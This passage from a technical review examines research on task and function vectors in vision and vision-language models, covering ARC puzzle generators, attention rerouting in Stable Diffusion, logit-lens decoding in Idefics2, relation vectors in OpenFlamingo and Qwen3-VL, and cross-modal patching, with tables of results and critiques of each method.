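One version of the generator received the query and v, which takes up a single token. Another received the query and up to three complete demonstrations (5,406 tokens). A third received a learned token for each training task, which has to be fitted again for a new puzzle. Haim and McNamee tested each version without fine-tuning and with 400 steps of fine-tuning on the puzzle's own demonstrations, then reset the weights. The table gives the percentage of puzzles not used in the generator's training that each version solved exactly within two attempts.

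| Generator receives | ARC-AGI-1, no fine-tuning | ARC-AGI-1, fine-tuned | ARC-AGI-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition vector | 10.8 | 47.1 | 4.4 |
| Full demonstrations | 11.3 | 34.7 | 1.7 |
| Learned task token | n/a | 42.5 | 4.0 |

With fine-tuning, the model conditioned on the vector scored 12 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 than the model given the full demonstrations, and it used about a sixth of the computation per puzzle (6.2 × 10¹⁵ operations against 36 × 10¹⁵). The vector is computed from the demonstrations, so it can't contain more information than they do. Its advantage is the lower computation, which let the model train on four times as many examples in about the same GPU time.

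This also held when Haim and McNamee trained both models for twice as long. After fine-tuning, the vector scored 49.3% and the full demonstrations 46.9%, a difference well within chance. Without fine-tuning, the full demonstrations led 19.2% to 14.2%, which was not significant either. The vector still needs less computation at test time.

Only the results without fine-tuning count as in-context learning, and the vector matters most in these. With v set to zero, 88% of the outputs were exact copies of the query. With another puzzle's vector, the model usually changed the grid but got only 40% of cells right, compared with 70% with the correct vector and 54.5% for copying the query. These controls, which the search on MAE-VQGAN lacked, show that the content of the vector determines what the generator does. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, however, the generator had learned most of what it needed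 directly from the demonstrations. Models with a missing or wrong vector then solved about 41% of the puzzles, compared with 47.1% with the correct one.

The method is not competitive at solving ARC. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the competition, lists a model with about 7 million parameters that reaches roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, although differences in data and scoring make the comparison loose. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry of December 2026 scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, in which a language model writes and tests programs for each puzzle. Haim and McNamee present their method as a proof of concept, with a single training run per version and only one of the two encoders.

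### A vector computed from outside

Hendel and colleagues took their vector from LLaMA's own processing of a prompt and put it back into the same model, so their results are evidence that the model uses such a representation. DINOv3, by contrast, encodes each grid separately. The experimenter does the subtraction, and the encoder does not use the result. A generator with 624 million parameters has to learn how to use each direction from 166,503 training tasks.

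The experiments therefore show that simple arithmetic can extract task information from embeddings, but not that a network extracts it this way on its own. As with the multi-task models in the previous section, the results may also have a less impressive explanation. Nearly all the generator's training tasks were synthetic recombinations of rules from ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so the vector may work partly by placing a new puzzle near ones the generator has already learned.

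The in-context vector, used in language models, is more similar to the intuition vector than Hendel's task vector is. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) computes it by contrasting a question followed by its correct answer with the same question followed by random words, then adds it to the hidden states at every layer and token. Like the intuition vector, it comes from a contrast, but it goes back into the model that produced it, so no new generator has to be trained.

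### In-context learning without a vector

A pretrained image model can also do visual in-context learning without a compact representation. *Stable Diffusion Models are Secretly Good at Visual In-Context Learning* (Oorloff, Sindagi and colleagues, 2025) describes SD-VICL, one of the six models that Halady and colleagues compared. SD-VICL leaves the weights of Stable Diffusion v1.5 unchanged and reroutes its attention. In an attention layer, each patch has a query vector Q (unrelated to the query image), a key K and a value V. The layer compares one patch's Q with every patch's K and uses the matches to weight an average of the V's. Normally all three come from the same image, but SD-VICL takes Q from the query image C, K from the example input A, and V from the example output B.

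update = softmax( Q_C · K_Aᵀ / (τ√d) ) · V_B

Here d is the length of the vectors, and τ controls how sharply the layer favours the best matches. If a query patch shows a dog's ear, it matches the ear in the example photo, and the layer retrieves the patch at the same position in the example output, which is white for segmentation.

With one example, this method scored 0.439 on segmentation, compared with 0.350 for MAE-VQGAN in the same test. With five examples, the method scored 0.555. It located 77% of body joints correctly, compared with 11% for MAE-VQGAN. The method has to match the two photos to each other. When Oorloff and colleagues took the keys from the example output instead, segmentation fell from 0.555 to 0.125, because that output is a silhouette, with no ears or paws to match.

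SD-VICL does not condense the task into a representation that could replace the examples. It uses every patch of the examples at each of 70 denoising steps, and one output takes about 38 seconds on an A100 GPU. The rule is also partly built in, because the formula assumes that each part of the output corresponds to the same place in the input. This assumption suits segmentation and colouring but not tasks that move things around, which may be why SD-VICL could not rotate or mirror images in tests by Halady and colleagues.

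## How a task representation forms across the layers of a vision-language model

Unlike MAE-VQGAN, a vision-language model that answers in text has a last token to examine. Luo and colleagues recorded the activation at that token in each of the 32 layers of Idefics2, the most accurate of their three models. Idefics2 can learn from image demonstrations, which LLaVA-v1.5 cannot, because its developers trained it on documents that mix images and text.

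Each prompt contains five demonstrations, with "Q:" before the input and "A:" before the answer. In the text version of the capitals task, the input is the word "Greece" and the answer is "Athens". In the image version, a picture of the Greek flag replaces the word, while the answer remains text. The prompt ends with "A:" and no answer. Luo and colleagues take the hidden state of this last colon, the final delimiter, as the task vector. The colon plays the same role as the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' experiments.

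### Decoding a hidden state into words

To find out what the colon's hidden state contains at each layer, Luo and colleagues use a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally turns only its last hidden state into words. It rescales the state to a standard size, multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operation to the hidden state h(ℓ) after an earlier layer ℓ:

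p(ℓ) = softmax( W · norm(h(ℓ)) )

Suppose hidden states have two numbers and the vocabulary has two words, "city" with the row (2, 0) and "colour" with the row (0, 2). If we ignore the rescaling, a hidden state of (3, 1) gives "city" a score of 6 and "colour" a score of 2, so "city" gets a probability of 98%.

The logit lens may fail at intermediate layers, because training only requires the last hidden state to decode into sensible words. It often works because every layer adds to the same running sum, so a direction that means "city" at the end can mean much the same a few layers earlier. This assumption becomes less safe in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction, the Jacobian lens, which decodes J(ℓ)·h(ℓ) instead of the hidden state h(ℓ). The matrix J(ℓ) describes how a small change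 at layer ℓ alters the final hidden states, averaged over a thousand prompts. If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, the two lenses would be the same. The Jacobian lens recovers meaningful words in some earlier layers where the logit lens produces nothing interpretable.

### From the colon to the task to the answer

In Idefics2, the decoded words go through three phases. In about the first half of the layers, the colon decodes to "auf", German for "on". It does this whatever the prompt, so the word is unrelated to the task. The model probably uses one table to turn tokens into vectors and another to turn vectors back into tokens, so an input need not decode to itself. In the next 40% of the layers, the colon decodes to words that summarise the task, such as "headquarters" or "cities" for the capitals task. In the last 10%, it decodes to the answer.

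*Task Vectors are Cross-Modal* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024), the first version of the paper, shows this sequence as three curves, for the input, the task and the answer. Luo and colleagues picked one word for each: "auf", a task word such as "capital", and the correct answer for that prompt. They then rescaled the three probabilities to add up to 1:

relative probability of the task word = p(task) / [ p(input) + p(task) + p(answer) ]

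These curves can make a phase look more distinct than it is. If "auf" and the answer each had a probability of 0.1% and "capital" had 0.8%, the task curve would be at 80%, even though the model gave 99% of the probability to words other than these three. The curves would also not show a fourth phase in which the token decoded to something else.

The appendix has a check that avoids this problem. For each task, Luo and colleagues ran 100 prompts with different demonstrations and counted the most probable word in each. At the lowest layer it was "auf" for all six tasks, with text and with images. At layer 28 most of the common words were answers or the beginnings of answers, such as "Rome", "Bang" (presumably Bangkok) and "Can" (presumably *Canis*). The boundary is not sharp, because "capital" was still common at layer 28.

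Text and image prompts differed most in the middle phase. Luo and colleagues averaged the vectors from many prompts and decoded the average. The table lists the most probable words, excluding repeats and non-word symbols.

| Task | Example | Decoded from text demonstrations | Decoded from image demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Greece → Athens | headquarters, cities, city, cidade, centro | headquarters, administr, cities, city |
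| Country to currency | Italy → Euro | currency, dollar, dollars | currency, undefined, dollars |
| Animal to Latin name | Gray wolf → *Canis lupus* | species, genus, habitat, mamm, american | species, genus, mamm, spec, creature |
| Animal to its young | Common dolphin → calf | pup, babies, baby, called, young | young, species, scriptstyle, animal, teenager |
| Food to colour | Persimmon → orange | yellow, pink, green, purple, orange | green, yes, yellow, verd |
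| Food to flavour | Strawberry → sweet | flavor, taste, mild, flav, tastes | yes, none, anger, cerca, vegetables |

The top word is the same for text and images in the first three tasks. This is more surprising for images, because the model could have encoded tasks given as images in directions that don't correspond to any sensible word. The summary from images is vague for the task of naming an animal's young, and there is no summary for the flavour task. Even at layer 28, the common words for flavour from images included "purple" and "green" along with "sweet" and "bitter".

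The model also performed poorly on the tasks with poor decodings. When Luo and colleagues prompted Idefics2 with image demonstrations, it named 71% of capitals correctly, but scored only 35% on flavours and 12% on the young of animals. Always giving the most common answer among the demonstrations would have scored 31% and 18% on those two tasks. So the summaries are probably missing at least partly because the model failed to work out the task, and not only because of a weakness in the lens. Six tasks are too few to establish a general pattern.

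### What the decoded words leave out

The summaries in the middle phase differ in kind. "Currency" names a category, while "yellow, pink, green" are possible answers to the colour task, so for that task the middle phase could equally be an early answer phase, before the model settles on one answer. When Luo and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with a short instruction asking for the colour of the food, the vector decoded to "colors", "color" and "colour". Although both prompts specify the same task, the vector seems to reflect the range of possible answers when the prompt contains demonstrations, and only the task's name when it contains an instruction.

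A vector can also carry a task without decoding to any relevant word. The instruction for currencies contains the word "currency", yet its vector decoded to non-word symbols and the fragment "itos". Patching this vector into runs on pictures of flags still produced the right currency 22% of the time, compared with 0% without any task information. Conversely, as the first section described, Todd and colleagues built vectors that decoded to the same words as their capitals vector but did far worse at producing capitals. The decoded words are therefore a useful label for a vector, but they don't describe everything it contains.

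When "Auf" is the top word in the first phase, the output matrix cannot yet decode the task, but the task may already be present in another form. Gurnee and colleagues found a broadly similar layout in text with their corrected lens. Roughly the first third of the layers gave noisy results, the middle layers held abstract concepts, and the last layers held the coming output. Early layers can therefore look noisy or uninformative with text as well as images, and how many do depends partly on the tool.

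Patching indicates more directly where the task is usable. Luo and colleagues extracted vectors from text demonstrations, patched them into runs on image queries and measured accuracy at every layer. Accuracy peaked at layer 16 of 32 in Idefics2, about where the summaries replace "auf", and at layer 15 of 32 in LLaVA-v1.5. In Mantis-Fuyu, the early-fusion model, it peaked noticeably later, at layer 23 of 36.

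Accuracy had a single sharp peak for four of the tasks, but for the two food tasks it rose and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues suggest that it levelled off because the food tasks have few possible answers. A vector from a late layer is close to an answer for some other food, and with so few colours, an answer such as "green" will often be right for the new food too. Late-layer accuracy on the food tasks is therefore weak evidence that the vector still contains the task.

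Luo and colleagues traced the phases only in Idefics2, and the timing may differ in other models. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3, demonstration labels attend to the right image regions in middle layers, but the last token barely attends to the demonstrations until late layers. That would leave the last token far fewer layers for a task phase.

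### Vectors that group by task

Besides decoding the vectors into a handful of words, Luo and colleagues compared them directly, using vectors from the same middle layer. They drew 30 at random for each combination of task and modality and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. For comparison, they made a second plot of the embeddings of the demonstration inputs (the flags and country names) at that layer, leaving out the template and the answers.

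The inputs grouped by modality, with images separate from words, but the task vectors grouped by task. Vectors from flags and from country names lay together when the task was to name the capital. Subject matter alone cannot explain this, because each task had its own group even though the capital and currency tasks both use countries and two other tasks both use animals.

The exceptions were the food tasks, which overlapped. With image demonstrations, the most common words decoded at layer 18 included "none", "yes", "oxy" and "verd" for both colour and flavour. The model seems to have formed much the same vector for the two tasks, which would explain both the overlap and why it sometimes produced colours when the task was flavour.

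A t-SNE plot preserves neighbours but not distances, so it can't show how far apart the groups are. They may be fairly close, since vectors for different tasks in Idefics2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.58. The vectors therefore have a good deal in common regardless of task, and some of this presumably comes from the colon and template that the prompts share.

The grouping of the inputs needs similar caution. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026), which studies a Jacobian lens for vision-language models, found that different images tended to decode to the same uninformative words, which hid the name of the object. Huang and Wang assume that all images share a large common component, and they subtract an average over ordinary photographs before decoding. If every image embedding is the sum of a shared image offset and content, a large offset will put all the images together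 on a plot even if their content matches that of the corresponding words.

Models that generate images as well as text provide similar evidence. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) cites a finding that image and text tokens stay nearly perpendicular through all the layers, but its own experiments show that the text and image vectors for many concepts point in similar directions. Images and words can therefore have something in common inside the model even when their tokens are grouped by modality.

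A more serious objection is that the answers are the same text in both kinds of prompt, whether "Athens" follows a flag or the word "Greece". In GPT-J, the heads that matter most for the task attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. If Idefics2 works the same way, the representation at the colon could draw on the same city names in both kinds of prompt, and the vectors would group by task even if the model had not related any image to its answer.

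Two results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The flavour task has the same kind of answers in its text and image versions, yet its vectors decode to "flavor" with text demonstrations and "yes" with images. Instructions contain no example answers, yet most of their vectors decode to similar summaries, such as "species" and "baby". Prompts that keep the answers but remove the inputs would show how much the answers contribute on their own.

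### Why a shared vector is not a foregone conclusion

Training on images with matching text may not be enough to explain why a vision-language model forms a shared task representation for image and text prompts. A caption describes one image, so it gives the model a reason to relate a picture of the Greek flag to the words "Greek flag". Naming capitals is a relation between inputs and answers across several demonstrations, which no single flag shows, and the model stores this task at a colon, which is neither an image nor a caption. The last layers must converge because the model has to produce the same word, "Rome", from either kind of prompt, but this requirement doesn't force the middle layers to converge.

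Luo and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation of why models represent a task similarly however it is specified. One possibility they mention is that language and perception have a similar internal structure because both describe the same world. Another is that a model can't memorise every way of specifying a task, so it has to share representations among them. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes more specifically that a model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in its middle layers, whatever their language or modality. The logit lens decodes this shared space into the language that dominated training, and LLaVA behaves similarly when it processes images.

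A simpler possible explanation for Idefics2 is that it inherited the vector from Mistral, the language model inside it. If the adapter turns a flag into input that Mistral processes roughly as it processes "Greece", Mistral will produce its usual vector at the colon. The decodings and plots can't distinguish this explanation from the others, because all the explanations predict the same vector.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model often uses disjoint circuits for matching text and image tasks, such as counting objects in a list or in a picture. A circuit here is the smallest set of components that preserves more than 80% of the model's behaviour on the task. The attention heads that bring a task to the last token may therefore differ between flags and country names, even where the resulting vectors are similar.

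## Attention heads that carry visual relations

Luo and colleagues patched the colon's whole hidden state, so their results do not identify which attention heads carry task information to the colon. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) used the causal mediation method of Todd and colleagues to look for such heads. Their tasks are relations between two objects in a picture, such as "above" or "holding". The answers depend on the picture, unlike fixed facts such as a country's capital.

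The study used two small vision-language models, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Qwen3-VL puts image tokens and text in one sequence. OpenFlamingo keeps the image out of the sequence and adds one attention layer for every two ordinary blocks, where the text tokens attend to the output of an image encoder.

### A relation that the query does not give away

Suppose a picture shows a lamp near the centre, with a shoe above it and other objects around it. A demonstration of "above" consists of this picture and the text "Q: lamp. A: shoe." After four such demonstrations, the model gets a new picture and the name of one object in it, and must name the object above that one. The word "above" never appears in the prompt.

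Fu and colleagues built 7,000 synthetic pictures from cutouts of 32 objects that both models could name, and 1,000 more from ten other objects. Each picture has a central object, four neighbours (above, below, left and right), and a sixth object further away. Because every picture contains all four relations, a model can't use the query to work out which relation the demonstrations share. This avoids a weakness of the tasks used for MAE-VQGAN, where the query's appearance was almost enough to identify the task.

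The second image set consists of photographs from GQA, a question-answering dataset with labelled objects and relations. Fu and colleagues selected 4,226 photographs for seven spatial relations, such as "behind" and "next to", and 1,413 for five relations they call agentic (carrying, holding, riding, sitting on and wearing). Photographs are a less strict test because general knowledge can help a model answer. If the object is "man" and the relation is "riding", "horse" is a good guess even without the picture.

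The table gives the percentage of correct answers from ordinary prompting.

| Model | Demonstrations | Synthetic | GQA spatial | GQA agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 0 | 4.8 | 11.8 | 21.8 |
| OpenFlamingo | 4 | 9.7 | 19.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 57.7 |

On the synthetic pictures, picking one of the other five objects at random would score 20%. Qwen3-VL scored about 20% without demonstrations and only seven points more with four demonstrations. OpenFlamingo scored below 10%, so it must often have named something other than those five objects.

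The models in Fu's experiments seem to fail mainly at inferring the relation from the demonstrations, and poor visual perception is probably a smaller factor. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed models three objects in a row or column and stated the relation in the question. Four of their five models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly, including Qwen2-VL-2B, which is smaller than Qwen3-VL-4B. Three objects are easier than six, but the difference in accuracy seems too large for that to be the main explanation. The averages that go into a function vector in Fu's experiments come from prompts that the model mostly gets wrong.

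### Extracting the vector for "above"

Fu and colleagues average each head's last-token output over four-shot prompts in which every demonstration shows "above". In their altered prompts, the four demonstrations each show a different relation (above, below, left or right). In these prompts, they replace one head's output at a time with its average and rank the heads by how much this raises the probability of the correct object. The function vector v is the sum of the top ten heads' averages. They test v by adding it to the last token's hidden state at a middle layer when the prompt contains only a new picture and an object name.

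The altered prompts are more carefully matched than Todd and colleagues' shuffled prompts, which contained false pairs such as "Greece → Tokyo". Each demonstration is still a true pair of neighbouring objects, but the four no longer share the same relation. Restoring a head that carries only the instruction "name a neighbour" should therefore make little difference. Fu and colleagues also choose a separate set of ten heads for each relation, whereas Todd and colleagues used one set for all tasks.

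In both models, a few heads in the intermediate layers had most of the effect. Other studies also find that relations depend on a small number of heads. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) applies causal mediation to questions that state a spatial relation, and locates the important heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B around layers 16 to 20. Only two of the ten most important heads were also among the top ten for locating an object. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that heads for spatial and relational reasoning are scarcer than heads for other functions. These heads may differ in kind from those that Fu and colleagues found, which have to convey which relation the demonstrations share. When the question already states the relation, the important heads may be comparing positions in the picture.

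Their experiment lacks a comparison with other heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) argues that a clean causal test needs a baseline of heads chosen at random from similar depths, with the draw repeated many times. Without that baseline, the experiment can't rule out that an extracted vector raises accuracy just by making the model more likely to name some object in the picture.

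This is a real possibility for OpenFlamingo. Its extracted vectors for the four relations were nearly identical, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.96, so only small differences could separate "above" from "below". Qwen3-VL's vectors were more distinct, with similarities from −0.02 to 0.56. Swapping the vectors would be an easy check, since every synthetic picture contains all four relations. If the "below" vector made the model name the object below, that would show that the vector specifies the relation. Fu and colleagues do not report a swap.

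### Layer, number of heads and number of shots

On the synthetic pictures, the extracted vector worked best when Fu and colleagues added it around layer 19, and had less effect in early and late layers. When they later trained the vectors for the photographs, they used layer 8, so no single layer seems right for all relation vectors.

An experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests why inserting a relation vector in late layers is too late. They asked Qwen2-VL-7B about two pictures of coloured squares, then copied the last token's hidden state from the first run into the second. For example, the answer in the first run might be the third square, which is black, while the third square in the second picture is blue. Copying the state at any layer up to 19 did not change the second run's answer. Copying it at layers 20 to 22 changed the answer to "blue", and copying it from layer 23 onward changed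 it to "black". The last token thus acquires the position of the right object before its colour. If Fu's models work similarly, a vector that specifies the relation has to be inserted before the model determines the position. The layer numbers are not comparable because the models differ.

Fu and colleagues also varied the number of heads in the sum from 1 to 50. Accuracy rose quickly, peaked at about 6 to 12 heads, and then declined. They attribute the decline to noise from heads that have little to do with the relation. The size of the vector could also be a cause, because each extra head makes the sum larger unless the outputs cancel, and too large a vector lowers accuracy. Rescaling every sum to the same length would separate the two explanations.

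Adding everything at one layer may not be best either. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) got higher accuracy in text models by distributing the intervention than by simply aggregating the heads' outputs.

The number of demonstrations in the extraction prompts made little difference. Vectors from two-shot and four-shot prompts performed about equally well, and those from eight-shot prompts were sometimes slightly worse. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model as small as OpenFlamingo-4B has trouble integrating longer prompts.

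### Tuning the vector with the model frozen

Fu and colleagues then used the extracted vector as a starting point for training. They kept every weight of the model fixed and adjusted only v, using gradient descent to minimise

L(v) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(correct object in example i, with v added)

The prompts contained no demonstrations. Training on the synthetic relations made ten passes through 1,000 labelled pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on pictures made from the ten objects absent from training.

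| Method | OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Extracted vector | 11.0 | 23.3 |
| Tuned vector | 13.6 | 72.2 |

For Qwen3-VL, the extracted vector scored two points higher than in-context learning and about three points higher than picking an object at random. Tuning the vector added another 49 points. OpenFlamingo stayed below the 20% accuracy expected from random picking even after tuning, so the evidence that a vector can make a model apply a relation to new objects comes almost entirely from Qwen3-VL. On photographs of spatial relations, tuned vectors more than doubled zero-shot accuracy and outperformed both the extracted vectors and prompting with four demonstrations.

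Fu and colleagues write in the plain-language summary of *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* that roughly ten components carry most of the information about a relation. The ranking of heads supports the claim that a few matter much more than the rest. But if their summed outputs held most of the information needed to apply the relation, they should score above 23.3%.

Extraction accounted for a far larger share of the gain, more than half, in a text-only experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) extracted vectors for relations between words and then tuned them. On simple relations, such as country to capital, GPT-J scored 5% without a vector, 54% with the extracted vector and 87% with the tuned one.

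### Does the tuned vector show what the model represents?

Gradient descent can find any direction that makes the correct answers more likely, whether or not the model uses that direction when it processes demonstrations. Since most of Qwen3-VL's gain came from training on labelled examples, the tuned vector may be a product of that training and reveal little about how the model itself represents "above".

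Experiments on another kind of task show that many directions can produce much the same behaviour, so they can't all be the one the model normally uses. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that made the language model Gemma 3 12B treat a code name such as "City 12345" as a real city. They also computed a vector directly, by subtracting the code name's activations from those of the city's real name. Both kinds of vector worked in early layers, but they pointed in very different directions. Training from different random starts also produced vectors with low similarity to one another.

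Kang and colleagues started the training from random numbers, a control missing from the work on images. The resulting vectors were less accurate on average than those trained from an extracted vector, and in larger models they needed more training to get close. The extracted vector is therefore a useful starting point, but in text, training can achieve a good deal without it. For Qwen3-VL, where the extracted vector was very weak, we don't know how much the starting point contributes.

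The tuned vector's success on unseen objects still shows that Qwen3-VL already has most of the machinery for answering, and that one vector at the last token is enough to engage it. The vector is the same for every picture, so it can't contain the answers, and the frozen model has to find the right object in each new picture and name it. The vector also can't work just by favouring the names of the training objects, because none of them appears in this test. The result doesn't show that demonstrations engage the machinery in the same way, and at 21.3% they hardly engage it at all.

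The vector may also encode something simpler than the relation "above". In Fu and colleagues' synthetic pictures, the query object is always near the centre, and the object above it is always the highest of the five. A vector that encoded "name the object at the top of the picture" would do nearly as well, and testing with new objects in the same layout can't distinguish the two. Cui and colleagues found that the vision encoders in their models encode both absolute and relative position, so the information needed for this shortcut is probably available.

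Photographs are a better test for the shortcut because the query object can be anywhere. Fu and colleagues applied OpenFlamingo's vectors from the synthetic pictures to GQA photographs. The transferred vectors were about as accurate as vectors extracted from the photographs, and more accurate for some relations. This is evidence against a rule tied to the synthetic layout. However, it comes from OpenFlamingo, whose four vectors were almost identical, while the 72.2% figure comes from the other model.

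### Combining relations

If the vectors encode relations, a mixture of "above" and "right of" might work for "above right", which was not among the training relations. Fu and colleagues tested this with one-shot analogies. The model sees one source picture with a pair of objects, say a lamp x₁ and a shoe y₁ to its upper right. The experimenter adds each of the four basic vectors in turn and records the probability of "shoe". These probabilities become the weights of a composite vector:

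w(t) = P(y₁ | x₁, v(t)) / Σₛ P(y₁ | x₁, v(s))

v(composite) = Σₜ w(t) · v(t)

For example, if "shoe" has a probability of 0.30 with the "above" vector, 0.24 with "right of" and 0.03 with each of the other two, the sum is 0.60 and the weights are 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. The experimenter then adds the composite vector during a run on a new picture, without showing the model the source picture again.

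On the four diagonal relations, Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% with composite vectors and 28.7% with four demonstrations. OpenFlamingo scored 16.8% and 8.1%. The basic vectors were presumably the tuned ones, since Qwen3-VL's extracted vectors could hardly have reached 45%. The composite method therefore drew on the labelled training pictures, although none of them demonstrated a diagonal relation.

A single basic vector might explain much of this result. Judging by how the pictures were constructed, each test picture probably has an object in all four diagonal positions. The "above" vector would then leave two candidates, upper left and upper right, and a random choice between them would be right half the time. If the vector led to an upper object in 72% of cases, it would score about 36%. The composite scored 45.1%, which suggests that mixing helps, but the 36% is a rough estimate. Comparing each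 composite with its best single component would show how much the mixing adds.

Kang and colleagues separated the effect of tuning from that of mixing, again in text. They tested this with analogies between distant subjects, such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to wealth", and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely words. GPT-J scored 42.5% without a vector, 50.5% with composites of extracted, untuned vectors and 61.0% with composites of tuned ones. Mixing therefore helped somewhat even without tuning.

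Untuned vectors can also combine in vision-language models, at least for the attributes of objects. In *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) extracted whole hidden states from demonstrations about one attribute, such as colour or size, and added two of them to get a vector for a task involving both. They tested ten pairs of attributes on computer-generated scenes with an 8-billion-parameter Idefics model. The summed vectors averaged 66.5%, close to the 68.5% for vectors extracted from demonstrations of the combined task, while sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors averaged 38.6%. The match varied by model. For shape and colour in Qwen2-VL-7B, the sum scored 50% and the directly extracted vector 73%, and the match was weakest in LLaVA-1.5.

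## Carrying a task from text to images

In Idefics2, task vectors from flags lie close to task vectors from country names, but a plot can't show whether one could replace the other. Luo and colleagues tested this with cross-modal patching. They extracted a vector from a text-only prompt and inserted it into the model as it processed an image. If the model then does the task on the image, the vector must encode the task in a form that isn't tied to text inputs.

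### One task, step by step

With the capitals task and Idefics2, the procedure is as follows.

1. The model processes five text demonstrations, such as "Greece" with the answer "Athens", and the experimenter records the hidden state of the final colon after layer 16.
2. The model starts a new run on a picture of the Italian flag followed by "A:". This prompt contains no demonstrations and doesn't mention capitals.
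3. When the computation reaches layer 16, the experimenter overwrites the colon's hidden state with the recorded vector and lets the remaining layers finish.

If the model outputs "Rome", it got the task from the text and the country from the picture.

Each of the six tasks has 30 validation items and 100 test items. For each model, Luo and colleagues chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the validation items and used it for every task. An answer counts as correct only if the first token the model generates exactly matches the label. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on image queries.

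| Source of the task | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Text demonstrations in the prompt | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Text demonstrations, patched | 32 | 31 | 51 |
| Image demonstrations in the prompt | n/a | 18 | 43 |
| Image demonstrations, patched | n/a | 20 | 31 |

Always giving the most common answer among the demonstrations would score 14%, so text demonstrations in the prompt were nearly useless. A single vector from the same demonstrations, however, raised accuracy by 14 to 33 points. LLaVA-v1.5 can't learn from image demonstrations at all, but with a text vector it named the country's capital for 31% of flags.

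The gains varied across tasks. On the tasks about animals' young and foods' flavours, LLaVA-v1.5 with the vector merely matched the most-common-answer baseline, and it did slightly better with the demonstrations in the prompt.

Luo and colleagues also conclude that text examples can outperform image examples. In Mantis-Fuyu, the text vector did better than image demonstrations on all six tasks, whether the demonstrations were in the prompt or patched. In Idefics2, the advantage over image demonstrations in the prompt (51% against 43%) comes from a single task, the young of animals, where the text vector scored 62% and the image prompt 12%. Without that task, the averages are 48% and 49%. Luo and colleagues write on their project page that text examples can be "just as useful" as image examples, which fits the Idefics2 results better.

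When the demonstrations and the query were both images, patching lowered Idefics2's accuracy from 43% to 31% and left Mantis-Fuyu's about the same. The result for Idefics2 also depended on the template. With the template its developers recommend, patching vectors from image demonstrations scored 22%, because accuracy fell to 1 or 2% on colours and flavours, even though it rose to 78% on capitals. Accuracy with text vectors was stable, at 54%.

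Shi and colleagues found a smaller loss in experiments on object attributes, where the demonstrations and query again had the same form. On computer-generated scenes, three demonstrations in the prompt averaged 73.5%, five points more than the vector extracted from them. A vector thus usually loses some of what the demonstrations provide, and it does better in the cross-modal case largely because putting the demonstrations in the prompt works so badly there.

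### Why the prompt fails

When given text demonstrations followed by a picture, the models often captioned the picture or repeated the input instead of following the pattern. For example, they might answer "Italy" when shown the Italian flag. Accuracy was often close to what the models achieved with the query alone, which suggests to Luo and colleagues that the models ignore the text before the picture.

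The model nevertheless has the information it needs to do the task. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the model processes the demonstrations as it would if no picture followed, and a task vector forms at a colon before the picture. The model then fails to apply that vector to the picture, and patching forces it to. The late attention to demonstrations that Wang and Li measured in other models is consistent with this.

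Text demonstrations do sometimes work on pictures. Luo and colleagues built three more tasks from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs. They chose questions that recur across many photographs: what kind of food this is, what colour the man's shirt is, and what the man is holding. They dropped the question, so Idefics2 had to infer it from pairs of inputs and answers. The text version replaced each photograph with a detailed description written by another model.

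Here image demonstrations in the prompt scored 52% and text demonstrations scored 63%. Patching the text vector raised this to 69%, a gain of 6 points instead of 33. This may be because a detailed description resembles a photograph more than the word "Greece" resembles a flag, which may make it easier for the model to treat both as the same sort of input. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying the length of the descriptions.

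The food question also exposes a weakness in the scoring. Without any task information, Idefics2 scored 0% on it, although a caption of a photograph of pizza would normally contain the word "pizza". Presumably the caption began with another word, such as "A", so first-token scoring marked it wrong. The vector may therefore partly supply the format, an instruction to answer immediately with one word. Format can't explain the results for capitals, because "Italy" has the right format and is still wrong.

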